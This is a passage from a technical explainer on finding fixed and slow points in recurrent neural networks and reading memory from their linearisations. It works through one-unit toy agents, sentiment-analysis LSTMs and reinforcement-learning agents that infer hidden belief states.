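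A small q also doesn't guarantee that a fixed point is near. Along a direction with λ = 0.99, a state at distance d from the fixed point moves only 0.01d per step. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ allows a displacement of 0.014 per step, so the search accepts states up to 1.4 away. A single attractor with one slow direction could then appear on a plot as a line of accepted points almost 3 units long. BrainPy's tutorial interprets its 66 points as an approximate line attractor. This may be right, but the plot alone can't establish it at this tolerance. Repeating the search with a stricter tolerance would help distinguish a line attractor from a single fixed point with a slow direction. Maheswaranathan and colleagues varied their threshold and got similar results, which makes their line attractor more convincing.

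### When a slow point is enough

Rejecting a slow point, or ghost, can also be a mistake. For example, if the corridor of a T-maze gives x = −0.55 and an agent enters it with "right" stored at 0.9575, its state is still 0.72 after ten squares. The state doesn't cross zero until step 26, so the agent turns correctly in any corridor of up to 25 squares. A strict search finds only the fixed point at −0.987, which suggests that the agent cannot remember "right" at all, even though the slow point preserves that memory for long enough if the agent only ever sees ten-square corridors.

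We can estimate how long such a memory lasts from the displacement. Near the ghost, the state moves by about ε + 1.41d² per step, where ε is the displacement at the ghost and d is the distance from it, so the state takes roughly π/√(1.41ε) steps to pass. For ε = 0.0086 this is 28 steps, close to the 26 that the agent takes from its upper memory to zero. With x = −0.533, even closer to the threshold, ε is 0.00008 and the estimate is about 295 steps. At this input q is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so a search with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ accepts the ghost as a fixed point.

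Between these two cases q fell by a factor of more than 10,000, but the memory lasted only about ten times longer, so a tolerance that looks very strict may still be too loose for a long episode. In this agent, the state takes 1,000 steps to pass a ghost only if the ghost's q is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A more direct check is to start the network at each candidate, hold the input constant, and run it for the length of an episode. Starting from 0.716 with x = −0.55, the state drifts to 0.58 in ten steps and crosses zero on the sixteenth.

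Slow points are also worth keeping because the exact fixed points of a real network can change more than its computation does. Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the recurrent weights of their network that averages two pulses. The sheet of slow points stayed in about the same place, although q rose everywhere on it and one fixed point separated from the sheet. The network still did its task with a mean squared error below 0.01.

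The search has to stop early to map such a sheet, because a descent that continues will move along the sheet towards one of the few exact fixed points or local minima, and the results will no longer show the sheet. Sussillo and Barak ended each descent as soon as q fell below a chosen cutoff.

*Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) took 1,000 states from each of two memory periods, minimised the speed starting from each state, and kept the 100 slowest results for further analysis instead of using a fixed speed cutoff. This makes networks easy to compare, but it always returns 100 points, even if a network has no slow points.

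Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of the post-delay epochs on working memory error reduction*, note that their gradient descent may stop at local minima, and they call these fixed points too. Their networks had to remember a colour for at most one second, or 50 time steps, so a point where the network's state changes slowly enough would work as well as a true fixed point, but the difference would matter for a claim about much longer delays.

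*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects to the whole practice, arguing that analysts choose the speed threshold subjectively and that a linear approximation is valid near a fixed point but not near a slow one. The one-unit agent partly supports the second objection. A linear approximation at the ghost predicts a constant drift of 0.0086 per step, which would move the state from 0.8 to 0.6 in 23 steps, but the move actually takes about 16. From 0.9575 to zero, the approximation predicts 111 steps, but the state takes 26.

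The approximation is much better over a shorter range. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo write that, for it to be trusted, the displacement at the slow point should be much smaller than the change that the Jacobian predicts for the deviations of interest. Sussillo and Barak tested the approximation by replacing their pulse-averaging network with a set of linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points, and switching at each moment to the one whose slow point was nearest the current state. The linear systems reproduced how the network stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067, and how it shifted the older one with an error of 0.074. So linear approximations at slow points can work if there are enough slow points and the state stays close to one of them.

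*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* instead fits a low-dimensional nonlinear model to the network's trajectories. Unlike a single linear approximation, such a model can contain several fixed points and cycles at once.

### Other search methods

The alternative that needs the least computation is to hold the input fixed and run the network forward until it settles. This needs no gradients, and it finds a state that the agent would actually reach. *Fixed-Point RNNs* (2025) relies on Banach's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that every starting state converges to the same fixed point if the update always brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed proportion. An agent with two stored memories can't satisfy this condition, because its attractors stay apart. Each run then finds only the attractor whose basin contains its starting state. The state may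 also enter a limit cycle and never settle. Convergence is slow when λ is close to 1. With λ = 0.999, reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 6,900 steps. Forward runs are still a good check on the standard search, which should have found every attractor they reach.

Newton's method solves f(h, x) = h directly. At each step it replaces the network with its linear approximation and jumps to the fixed point of that approximation:

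h_new = h − (J − I)⁻¹(f(h, x) − h)

Close to a fixed point, Newton's method roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step, and it finds saddles as easily as attractors. This convergence is guaranteed only if the starting point is close enough and the Jacobian J has no eigenvalue of 1 at the fixed point. Each step solves a linear system with one equation per state variable, which is practical for a few hundred units.

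Near a slow point, J − I is almost impossible to invert, and the steps in Newton's method become very large. In the one-unit agent with x = −0.55, the method goes from 0.75 to 0.64, 0.72 and then −0.73, before converging to −0.987. It finds the true fixed point but does not reveal the slow point. Broyden's method saves computation by estimating the Jacobian from earlier steps. *Fixed-Point RNNs* notes that this requires extra memory and that the method is vulnerable to badly conditioned problems, in which some directions are much flatter than others.

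Katz and Reggia developed a search that does not depend on many random starts. They choose a direction c and consider all states at which the displacement is some multiple α of c. These states generally form a curve, called the directional fiber. The displacement at a fixed point is zero, which is 0 times any c, so every fixed point lies on the curve. The algorithm follows the curve and records a fixed point wherever α reaches zero. With one unit, every displacement is a multiple of c, so the curve is the whole range of h. At x = −0.55, the algorithm passes h = 0.716 without α reaching zero and finds only the fixed point at h = −0.987.

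With more units, each step moves a short distance along the curve's tangent and then uses Newton's method to return to the curve. For tanh networks with an invertible weight matrix, Katz and Reggia prove a limit on step length that keeps Newton's method from landing on the wrong part of the curve. Each step requires solving a system of linear equations, and following a curve can take many steps. The proof covers only single steps. Following the curve may still miss some fixed points, because the curve may have separate pieces and the method follows only one.

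Katz and Reggia compared their fiber method with a standard search on one 64-unit network. The fiber method found 694 fixed points that the standard search missed, but missed 476 that the standard search found. They checked whether misclassified slow points could explain this difference of 218, and even on their most pessimistic assumptions, at most 86 points were in doubt. Trained agents may have far fewer fixed points than this network, but the result is a good reason to treat the number found as a minimum.

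An analyst can compute fixed points exactly if the network is piecewise linear, most commonly because it is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If the analyst assumes which of the M units have positive states, the update becomes a linear map plus a constant, and one matrix calculation gives its fixed point. This is a fixed point of the network only if its positive and negative units match the assumed pattern. There are 2^M patterns, about a million for 20 units and 10³⁰ for 100, so checking them all soon becomes impossible.

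*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) presents a shortcut called SCYFI. It starts from a random pattern and solves for the fixed point. If the solution belongs to a different pattern, the algorithm tries that pattern next. The search often takes time roughly proportional to the number of units, and it finds repeating cycles as well as fixed points. Its solutions are exact up to rounding, so it needs no tolerance and a slow point can't be mistaken for a fixed point. But the algorithm stops after a set number of random starts, so its list may be incomplete. It also doesn't apply to tanh networks, GRUs or LSTMs, which most recurrent agents use.

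*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) starts from the fixed points that SCYFI finds and traces the surfaces along which states approach or leave a saddle. The surface along which states approach the saddle can form the boundary between two basins, so tracing it shows which states lead to which memory.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) point out that even with a list of fixed points, it is hard to choose which one to linearise around. They therefore train a set of switching linear systems together with the network, so that the points are learned during training. This requires the analyst to train the network again, so the result describes the new network and may not describe an agent already trained and deployed.

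### Software

The best-known package is FixedPointFinder, which Golub and Sussillo published in 2018. It began as a TensorFlow tool, and its documentation now also lists PyTorch. According to its entry on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the code last changed on 30 July 2024, and seven issues were open in April 2026. Researchers still use it, sometimes with modifications. *JEDI*, for example, adapted it for networks that run without input.

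BrainPy's SlowPointFinder, modelled on earlier code from Google, works with JAX, a newer numerical library. The user supplies a function that computes the next state from the current one, and the tool minimises the speed, then filters the results by speed, uniqueness and distance. Another library, canns, has a FixedPointFinder for BrainPy models, with a default tolerance of 10⁻¹² and a limit of 5,000 iterations. If many descents reach that limit, the analyst should raise it before concluding that the network has few fixed points.

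None of these tools can choose which input to hold constant. The user has to compute x beforehand and pass the tool only the recurrent unit, with its full state. FixedPointFinder's age is not a serious obstacle, because the core of the search is short enough to write from scratch in PyTorch or JAX.

The one-unit agent is a convenient test for any implementation. With x = 0, the search should return −0.9575, 0 and 0.9575. With x = −0.55 and a tolerance of 10⁻¹², it should return only −0.987. Loosening the tolerance to 10⁻⁴ should add the slow point at 0.716.

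## Linearising around a fixed point to measure memory

An analyst can use a linear approximation of the update map near each fixed point to find which inputs leave a trace in the hidden state and how long that trace lasts. A list of fixed points alone shows only where the state can rest.

Suppose h* is a fixed point under the held input x*. Write the current state as h* + Δh and the current input as x* + Δx, where both deviations are small. To first order, the next state is

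h' ≈ f(h*, x*) + JΔh + BΔx

J is the Jacobian. B is the matching table of slopes for the input, each giving the change in one unit at the next step per small change in one component of x. Since f(h*, x*) = h*, subtracting h* from both sides leaves

Δh' ≈ JΔh + BΔx

At a slow point, the displacement stays on the right-hand side as a constant. The equation is linear, so the effects of separate inputs add up. An input deviation Δx first changes the state by BΔx, and k steps later it contributes JᵏBΔx, regardless of later inputs.

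In the one-unit agent, h' = tanh(2h + x), the memory at 0.9575 has J = 0.166 and B = 0.083. For an input of −0.1, the approximation predicts a change of −0.0083, and the true change is −0.0092. For an input of −1, it predicts −0.083, and the true change is −0.234. It also can't predict that three such inputs in a row switch the agent to its other memory, because a stable linear system has only one fixed point. For a large input, the analyst can compute the first step exactly, as f(h*, x) − h*, and use J only for later steps. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed the state after words such as "not" this way.

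### Eigenvalues and time constants

If J has a full set of eigenvectors, any deviation is a sum of parts, one along each eigenvector, and each part evolves independently of the others. These parts are the modes of the system. Each step multiplies a mode by its eigenvalue λ, so after k steps its size has changed by a factor of |λ|ᵏ. Setting this equal to e^(−k/τ) for a decaying mode, or e^(k/τ) for a growing one, gives the time constant:

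τ = |1/ln|λ||

| Magnitude of λ | τ in steps | Size after 10 steps | Size after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.001 | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1.05 | 20.5 | 1.63 | 132 |

The last row shows a problem with reporting time constants alone. τ doesn't show whether a mode shrinks or grows, and it is above 10 whenever |λ| lies between about 0.905 and 1.105. A count of "long time constants" therefore mixes slow decay, which preserves a memory for a while, with slow growth, which carries the state away from the fixed point. The two should be counted separately. Long time constants are also sensitive to small errors in λ, since changing λ from 0.999 to 0.9995 doubles τ.

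A time constant measures how long a deviation from one fixed point lasts, not how long the network remembers which of several attractors it is in. At the fixed point 0.9575, the one-unit agent has a time constant of only 0.56 steps, yet it remembers the cue's direction forever. The short time constant means that the agent corrects errors quickly and soon forgets how strong the cue was.

A decaying memory can last longer than its time constant τ. The other one-unit agent, h' = tanh(0.9h + x), has a single fixed point with τ = 9.5, but without noise it still turns the right way after 100 squares. If noise hides anything below 1% of the original deviation, a memory lasts about 4.6 time constants, or 44 steps for this agent. The analyst can compare this duration with the delay in the task, such as the time a navigating agent has to remember its goal.

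The approximation is least informative when |λ| is exactly 1. According to the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues cite to justify linearising, a system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue has magnitude 1. If one does, the linear approximation may not show whether nearby states approach the fixed point or leave it. For example, the updates h' = h − h³ and h' = h + h³ both have a slope of 1 at zero, but nearby states approach zero under the first and leave it under the second.

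### Rotation

Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a plane in which the deviation rotates. Their magnitude gives the growth or decay per step, and their angle θ gives the rotation per step, so a full turn takes 2π/θ steps. With a magnitude of 0.95 and an angle of 0.3 radians, a full turn takes about 21 steps, after which 34% of the deviation remains.

Rotation matters because a readout usually projects the state onto fixed directions. Suppose a T-maze agent stores its cue in the plane just described and turns right if the first coordinate is positive. If the cue initially sets the state along the positive first axis, the agent turns right after three squares but left after ten, when the coordinate is −0.59 times its starting value. An analyst who looked only at τ would correctly conclude that the agent still remembers the cue after ten squares, but would miss that it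 now turns the wrong way.

Ichikawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks on short-term memory tasks and found that they stored the input in the amplitude of transient oscillations instead of in steady activity. The oscillations took place on a slow manifold, a surface along which the state moves slowly. The state returned quickly to this surface after a disturbance, which made the memory robust to noise.

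### Which inputs are stored and which memories are read

Each eigenvalue has two kinds of eigenvector. A right eigenvector r satisfies Jr = λr and gives the direction in which the mode moves the state. A left eigenvector ℓ satisfies ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ and determines how much of a new deviation enters the mode. If each pair is scaled so that ℓ·r = 1, then an input deviation Δx changes an output with weights w, k steps after it first enters the state, by the sum over all modes of

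λᵏ (w·r)(ℓ·BΔx)

The last factor measures how strongly the input changes the mode, λᵏ measures how much of that change remains after k steps, and w·r measures how strongly the readout responds to the mode. An input affects a later action through a mode only if all three are large enough.

The left and right eigenvectors can point in quite different directions. Take two units with

J = [[0.99, 0.3], [0, 0.5]]

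The slow mode has λ = 0.99, right eigenvector r = (1, 0) and left eigenvector (1, 0.61). An input that moves only the second unit by 1 therefore has a lasting effect on the first unit, which climbs to about 0.57 and then decays with a time constant of 99.5 steps. An input that moves the two units by −0.61 and 1 has no lasting effect, although it moves the first unit directly. A readout that uses only the second unit is unaffected by the slow mode, because that mode lies entirely along the first unit.

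For a policy that chooses between actions by comparing scores, w should be the difference between the weights of two actions, because raising every score equally doesn't change the choice. Many agents also have a second readout that estimates future reward, so a memory may affect the estimate but not the action. An agent may still use a memory even if w·r is small at one fixed point. In the networks of Driscoll and colleagues, the stored direction could affect the output only after a change of input had rotated the ring.

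### Growth that the eigenvalues miss

Eigenvalues describe what happens to a deviation in the long run. In the short run, a deviation can grow even if every mode decays. Consider

J = [[0.9, 5], [0, 0.9]]

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the fixed point is stable with a time constant of 9.5 steps. But a deviation of 1 in the second coordinate adds 5 to the first at the next step, and continues to feed it while both decay. After k steps the first coordinate is 5k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹:

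| Step | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the deviation | 1 | 5.1 | 16.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

The deviation grows about 19-fold and takes 55 steps to fall below its original size. If this system were part of a larger network with several attractors, a small push could carry the state out of the basin of a stable fixed point.

The cause is the angle between eigenvectors. Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, explain that a matrix is normal if JJᵀ = JᵀJ, in which case its eigenvectors are at right angles and no deviation can grow unless some |λ| exceeds 1. In a non-normal matrix, the eigenvectors can be nearly parallel, and a small deviation can be the sum of two large parts that almost cancel. Changing the lower 0.9 in the example to 0.89 makes this visible. The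 unit deviation is then the sum of two parts about 500 long, pointing in almost opposite directions. They shrink at slightly different rates, so they stop cancelling, and the deviation reaches about 18.5 before both parts fade. (With two equal eigenvalues, as in the original example, J has only one eigenvector, and the sum over modes given above does not apply.)

An analyst can check for such growth by computing the largest singular value of Jᵏ for each k up to the length of an episode. This is the largest factor by which k steps can stretch a deviation. In the example it is 5.2 for one step and 19.4 for ten. *SALSA-RL* (2025), which studies the stability of reinforcement learning agents through a learned model of their actions, uses a related measure, the Kreiss constant. A high value indicates that an agent may behave unstably even if every eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude.

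Pushing the state in random directions is a poor substitute for this calculation. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) examines recurrent networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku, and finds that random disturbances never grew even though the largest singular value was about 5. We should expect this if the networks amplify only a few directions. In a network of 256 units, a random push typically has only about a sixteenth of its length along any one direction, so stretching that part fivefold still leaves it less than a third as long as the original push.

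This kind of growth can be a useful form of memory. Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, describe a chain in which each unit passes its activity to the next. A signal takes 100 steps to travel through 100 units, even though every eigenvalue of the chain is zero, which would suggest it has no memory. They also summarise a 2008 result by Ganguli and colleagues, who measured how much the current state of a noisy linear network reveals about all past inputs. Every normal network scores 1 on this measure regardless of its size, while some non-normal networks of N units score close to N.

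Orhan and Pitkow then used chains as the starting weights for nonlinear networks. In one task, a network had to reproduce ten digits after a delay of about 480 steps. Only 46 of the 462 runs that started from a chain reached the success criterion, but no network that started from normal weight matrices did. Networks that started from normal weights also became less normal during training. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) likewise found some non-normality in every trained network it studied. It also found that networks with different eigenvalue distributions can perform the same task, which means that a set of eigenvalues does not identify the task a network learned.

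*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) analyses the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies an image over 50 internal steps. At its fixed points, the largest eigenvalue had a median magnitude of 0.15, equivalent to a time constant of about half a step. The largest singular value had a median of 3.2 and reached 74. Training lowered the largest eigenvalue and raised the ratio of singular value to eigenvalue from about 7 to about 23, relative to an untrained recurrent core given the same image features.

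This network retains information for more than one step because it also keeps a running record of which units were active together. The eigenvalues do not describe this record, because Hannagan held it fixed when computing J. As the record changes, the fixed point moves, and the state follows one step behind. What the amplification does for the network is still unknown. Hannagan found that it does not explain the waves of activity that travel across the units.

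These calculations each use a single J, but an agent's Jacobian changes with its state and observations. The matrices [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0]] each have only zero eigenvalues, yet applying them alternately doubles some deviations at every step. For a sequence of real observations, the analyst should therefore multiply the Jacobians along the agent's path. If the agent's actions also affect its observations, the eigenvalues of the agent and environment together can differ from those of the agent alone.

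### The line attractor in sentiment networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues' study of sentiment networks is the leading example of measuring a network's memory from its linear approximation. They trained four types of network to judge whether a text was positive or negative: an LSTM, a GRU, a simpler gated network, and one without gates. They trained each type separately on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews, then analysed the best network for each combination of type and dataset.

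Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its hidden states, and its approximate fixed points lay along a curve in the same low-dimensional region. When the researchers started the network from states it had visited, with no further input, its hidden state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

Nearly all modes at these fixed points decayed quickly, but a few had eigenvalues close to 1. The slowest had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has around 175 words, the slowest mode retains about 84% of the first word's effect on it, and the next two retain about 17%.

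To find out what the slowest mode stores, Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated ℓ·BΔx for individual words. Positive and negative words gave large values of opposite sign, while neutral words gave values near zero. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve of fixed points, which lined up with the readout weights. Each positive word therefore moves the state slightly one way along this curve, and each negative word moves it the other way. Since λ is close to 1, it hardly matters when the word appeared. In effect, the network keeps a running tally of positive and negative words, and the readout gives the total.

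The result held with few exceptions across architectures and datasets, although the ungated network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. A model that ignores word order scored 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, which also suggests that counting accounts for most of the accuracy.

The linear approximation explains the mechanism better than it reproduces the network's behaviour. Linearising around the nearest fixed point at each step predicted the next state with an error of around 10%. These errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the poor result probably came from errors in the approximation rather than a need for nonlinear dynamics.

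Part of the remaining accuracy depends on faster modes. In Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's GRU, words such as "not" cause deviations that lie mostly within a plane and decay with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. An analysis that kept only the slowest mode would discard these deviations. B also changes when the state is off the line. A single linear system has a constant B, so it can't represent this change. When the researchers removed the part of the state in the plane at every step, the network still counted words but lost the effect of context.

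They also found that the last words of a review count for more than earlier ones, because a word's effect on the readout is strongest at first and settles over about 50 words. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of every review removed this extra weight, but lowered test accuracy by only 0.05%.

### Attractors in intent detection

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues recently applied the same approach to intent detection, the task of working out what a user wants from a request such as "play some music". They list fixed points for four networks, with 10 or 16 units each. These networks had three to five attractors each, fewer than the seven types of request, along with 4 to 16 saddles. The final states of the sentences still formed seven clusters, each closely aligned with the readout weights for its type of request.

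These clusters need not be attractors, because a request is short and the network's state only has to be in the right region when the sentence ends, even if it would not stay there. The study classifies fixed points by stability alone and does not report time constants, which would help show whether the state has time to settle.

The study also shows why the readout needs to be checked separately. In a second dataset, of questions about flights, requests for a flight number formed a fairly distinct cluster, but the readout weights for that request aligned poorly with the cluster. The network correctly identified only two of the eight test sentences that made this request. This shows one way a network can fail, but eight sentences are too few to reliably estimate how often it happens.

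### Why exact line attractors are fragile

A true line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along the line at every point. Training is very unlikely to produce one, because even a small change in a weight can destroy it. For example, suppose a unit multiplies its state by a and clips the result to between −1 and 1. If a = 1, every value in that range is a fixed point, so the unit can store any of them forever. If a = 0.99, zero is the only attractor, and every value decays to it with a time constant of 99.5 steps. If a = 1.01, zero becomes unstable and every other value drifts to one of two attractors, 1 or −1.

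Over a short period, however, the three units behave similarly. After ten steps, a stored value of 0.5 has become 0.45, 0.50 or 0.55.

*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) shows that this holds much more generally. A continuous attractor is a line, ring or higher-dimensional surface made up entirely of fixed points. In a model of how fruit flies track their heading, random changes to the weights broke a ring of fixed points into 2 to 12 isolated ones. But the ring survived as a closed curve that attracted nearby states, and the state moved slowly along it.

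A theorem explains this for systems in which the state moves towards the attractor much faster than along it. If the attractor is smooth and bounded, a small enough change to the system leaves a slow manifold of the same shape close to the original. The state still returns to this manifold after a disturbance, but now drifts along it. On average over the manifold, the memory error after t steps is at most t times the highest drift speed. In the clipped unit with a = 0.99, the speed is at most 0.01 per step, so the error after ten steps is at most 0.1.

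Ságodi and colleagues also trained ungated networks, LSTMs and GRUs to remember a direction on a circle or to keep track of a heading while turning. The solutions they examined all had a slow manifold that matched the circle. Most contained a series of stable fixed points with saddles between them, and a few had limit cycles. On the heading task, the drift speed limited the error at the training length of 256 steps. Over much longer periods, the error depended instead on the arrangement of fixed points, because the state eventually settled at a stable one. Networks with more fixed points had smaller errors because the nearest one was closer. Two networks that were equally accurate at 256 steps could therefore differ greatly in accuracy later.

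For an agent with episodes of known length, the drift speed along the line is therefore more informative than the exact number of fixed points on it. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports this speed for networks in which the activity of other units scales down each unit's response. On a task that required remembering a direction, the maximum speed was between about 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. The analyst should also compare the two slowest time constants, because the theorem applies only if motion towards the line is clearly faster than motion along it. In the sentiment LSTM, these time constants differed by a factor of about ten.

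## Agents that infer hidden facts from cues and rewards

Unlike the sentiment and intent networks, an agent that learns from reward doesn't train on examples labeled with the correct answer. If it needs to know a hidden fact, such as whether a reward is on its way, it has to infer that fact, and nothing in its training specifies how the hidden state should store the result. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) studies this in tasks simple enough to calculate the exact belief state and compare it with a network's memory. The networks in the study predict future reward but do not choose actions, so they correspond to an agent's value estimator, not its policy.

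### Two tasks with a known belief state

The tasks come from experiments in which mice smelled an odour and then received a drop of liquid. Each time step is 200 milliseconds, and the reward arrives 6 to 14 steps after the odour, most often around step 10. The wait for the next odour lasts at least 10 steps, after which an odour comes with a probability of 1/8 per step. In Task 1, a reward follows every odour. In Task 2, 10% of trials have no reward and no signal marks the omission, so after an odour the network can't observe whether a reward is coming or the wait for the next odour has already begun.

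The ideal way to track this is to update the belief state with Bayes' rule:

b'(i) ∝ P(o | i) Σⱼ P(i | j) b(j)

Here b(j) is the current probability of state j, and P(i | j) is the probability that the world moves from j to i. The sum over j gives the probability of next state i before the new observation. Multiplying by P(o | i), the probability of observation o in state i, shifts probability toward the states that fit the observation. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

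In Task 2, the belief that a reward is coming starts at 0.90 after an odour. If no reward arrives, the belief falls to about 0.87 after eight steps, 0.79 after ten, and zero after 14, because the last possible reward time has then passed. The full belief state has 25 entries, since it also tracks how long ago the odour or the reward came.

The belief update turns the current belief and an observation into the next belief, just as a recurrent network turns h and x into the next h. The belief update therefore also has fixed points, which an analyst can compare with the network's.

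Hennig and colleagues trained 12 GRUs with 50 units on each task, using temporal-difference learning. At each step, the network predicts the value V, a sum of future rewards discounted by 7% for each step of delay. One step later, it has received a reward r, possibly zero, and made a new prediction V'. The reward prediction error is r + 0.93V' − V, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The networks never received the hidden states or the beliefs.

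After training, the networks' prediction errors were nearly identical to those of a model that calculates value from the exact beliefs. These errors also matched the activity of dopamine neurons in mice, which responded less to later rewards in Task 1 and more to later rewards in Task 2. The beliefs explain this difference. In Task 1, a reward that has not come yet becomes more and more certain to come at the next step, but in Task 2, a long wait suggests that there will be no reward, so a late one is a surprise.

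### What a linear readout can show

Hennig and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned something like the beliefs by fitting a linear readout from the 50 units to the 25 belief probabilities and evaluating it on new trials. The readout explained 61% of the variance of the beliefs in Task 1 and 67% in Task 2, compared with 38% and 41% for the same networks before training. The increase is notable because the training target was a single number, the value, rather than the 25 probabilities.

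But predicting value does not require this much information. Networks with only two units learned to predict value well, although a linear readout recovered the beliefs from these networks much less accurately.

Accurately reading out beliefs from a network also doesn't show that the network has learned to update them. Hennig and colleagues built GRUs with random recurrent weights and trained only the value readout. When the random weights had a suitable scale, these networks predicted value nearly as well as fully trained ones, and a linear readout could recover the beliefs from them. A large random network responds to each odour and reward with a long, varied pattern of activity, and a readout can combine these patterns into almost any signal.

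### Fixed points while nothing happens

Hennig and colleagues therefore also compared the dynamics. They held the input at the null observation (no odour and no reward), because the other two observations always change the belief. Once the 10-step minimum wait for the next odour has passed, the chance of an odour is the same at every step. Another null observation then leaves the belief unchanged, so "waiting for an odour" is a fixed point of the belief update in both tasks.

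Task 2 has only one fixed point, because the expectation of a reward has to end after 14 empty steps. In Task 1, an odour is never followed by 14 empty steps without a reward, so the task does not define how the belief should change after that. A network's expectation of a reward could end at any later step, or it could last forever, which would give the network a second fixed point.

The researchers ran each network forward from 20 states that followed an odour or a reward, until the squared displacement fell below 10⁻⁵. All 12 Task 2 networks and 10 of the Task 1 networks had one fixed point. The other two Task 1 networks had a second fixed point that corresponded to expecting a reward.

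This search ran the networks forward, so it could find only attractors, because the state leaves a saddle along its unstable directions. If a saddle separates the two attractors in the two exceptional networks, the search would have missed it. The tolerance is also loose enough that a run can stop about 0.3 away from the true fixed point along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.99, so the second fixed points might be slow points. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting rewards in Task 1, because the reward always comes within 14 steps.

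Networks for the two tasks differ in how long they take to return to their fixed point, but hardly in how many fixed points they have. Hennig and colleagues took each network with a single fixed point, started it there, gave it one odour, and counted the empty steps until its state returned, a count they call the odour memory. Every Task 1 network had a longer odour memory than every Task 2 network, and most Task 2 networks returned soon after step 14, as the belief does. An eigenvalue at the fixed point would describe only the last part of this return.

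The reward memory is the same count after a reward. The exact belief returns 10 steps after a reward, which is sooner than after an odour in both tasks. All the trained networks measured also returned sooner after a reward, and in Task 2 this held for every network size from 2 to 100 units. By contrast, the best random networks took around 200 steps to return after an odour and about as long after a reward. The random networks also had a fixed point, so only the timing showed that their dynamics were unrelated to the task.

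### A memory that looks like a second fixed point

In another task, trials came in blocks of five, and the reward was 1 unit in some blocks and 10 in others. The network had to infer the current type of block from the rewards. The belief update for this task has two fixed points under the null observation, one for each type of block.

The trained networks also seemed to have two fixed points, but an example network had only one. Its state settled in one place after small rewards and in another after large ones, and the two states stayed distinct for 65 steps, the longest wait between trials in the training data. When the researchers continued the null observation for longer, the state from the large-reward block drifted to the small-reward state, which was the true fixed point.

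The network's memory of the block is therefore temporary, but it lasts as long as training required. After a much longer wait, the network should predict a small reward whichever block it was in. A plot of its activity during ordinary trials would not have revealed that the memory is temporary.

Hennig and colleagues chose these tasks partly because actions play no role in them, so the value is a weighted sum of the beliefs. In most tasks, the value also depends on the agent's future actions, and an agent that visits only some situations may learn little about the rest.

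### Unstable fixed points in agents that update badly

In *Neurocomputational Underpinnings of Suboptimal Beliefs in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kumar, Manoogian and colleagues analysed agents that choose actions, aiming to model decision-making in schizophrenia. Each agent moves a bucket along a line from 0 to 300 to catch bags dropped from a hidden helicopter, and has to infer the helicopter's position from where earlier bags landed. The bags land around that position with a standard deviation of 20. The search for fixed points could find unstable ones as well as attractors.

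The task has two conditions, and an input tells the agent which one applies. In the change-point condition, the helicopter has a 12.5% chance of jumping to a new position on each trial, so a large miss usually means that the agent should move the bucket. In the oddball condition, the helicopter drifts slowly, but 12.5% of bags land at a random position, so the agent should ignore a large miss. An earlier study found that people with schizophrenia tend to adjust too little in the change-point condition and too much in the oddball condition.

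The agents were tanh networks trained by an actor-critic method, in which one readout chooses actions and another estimates value. Kumar and colleagues varied four settings, with 50 training runs for each value:

| Setting | Deficit it represents | Where behaviour got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on later rewards (discount factor) | Altered dopamine signal | Below about 0.7 and above 0.95 |
| Scale of the learning signal | Weak dopamine responses | At lower scales |
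| Chance of adding random noise to the hidden state | Poor working memory | At higher chances |
| Minimum number of steps between weight updates | Reduced episodic memory | Below about 20 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 moved the bucket too little after change points and too much after oddballs, whereas one with a factor of 0.95 did well in both conditions.

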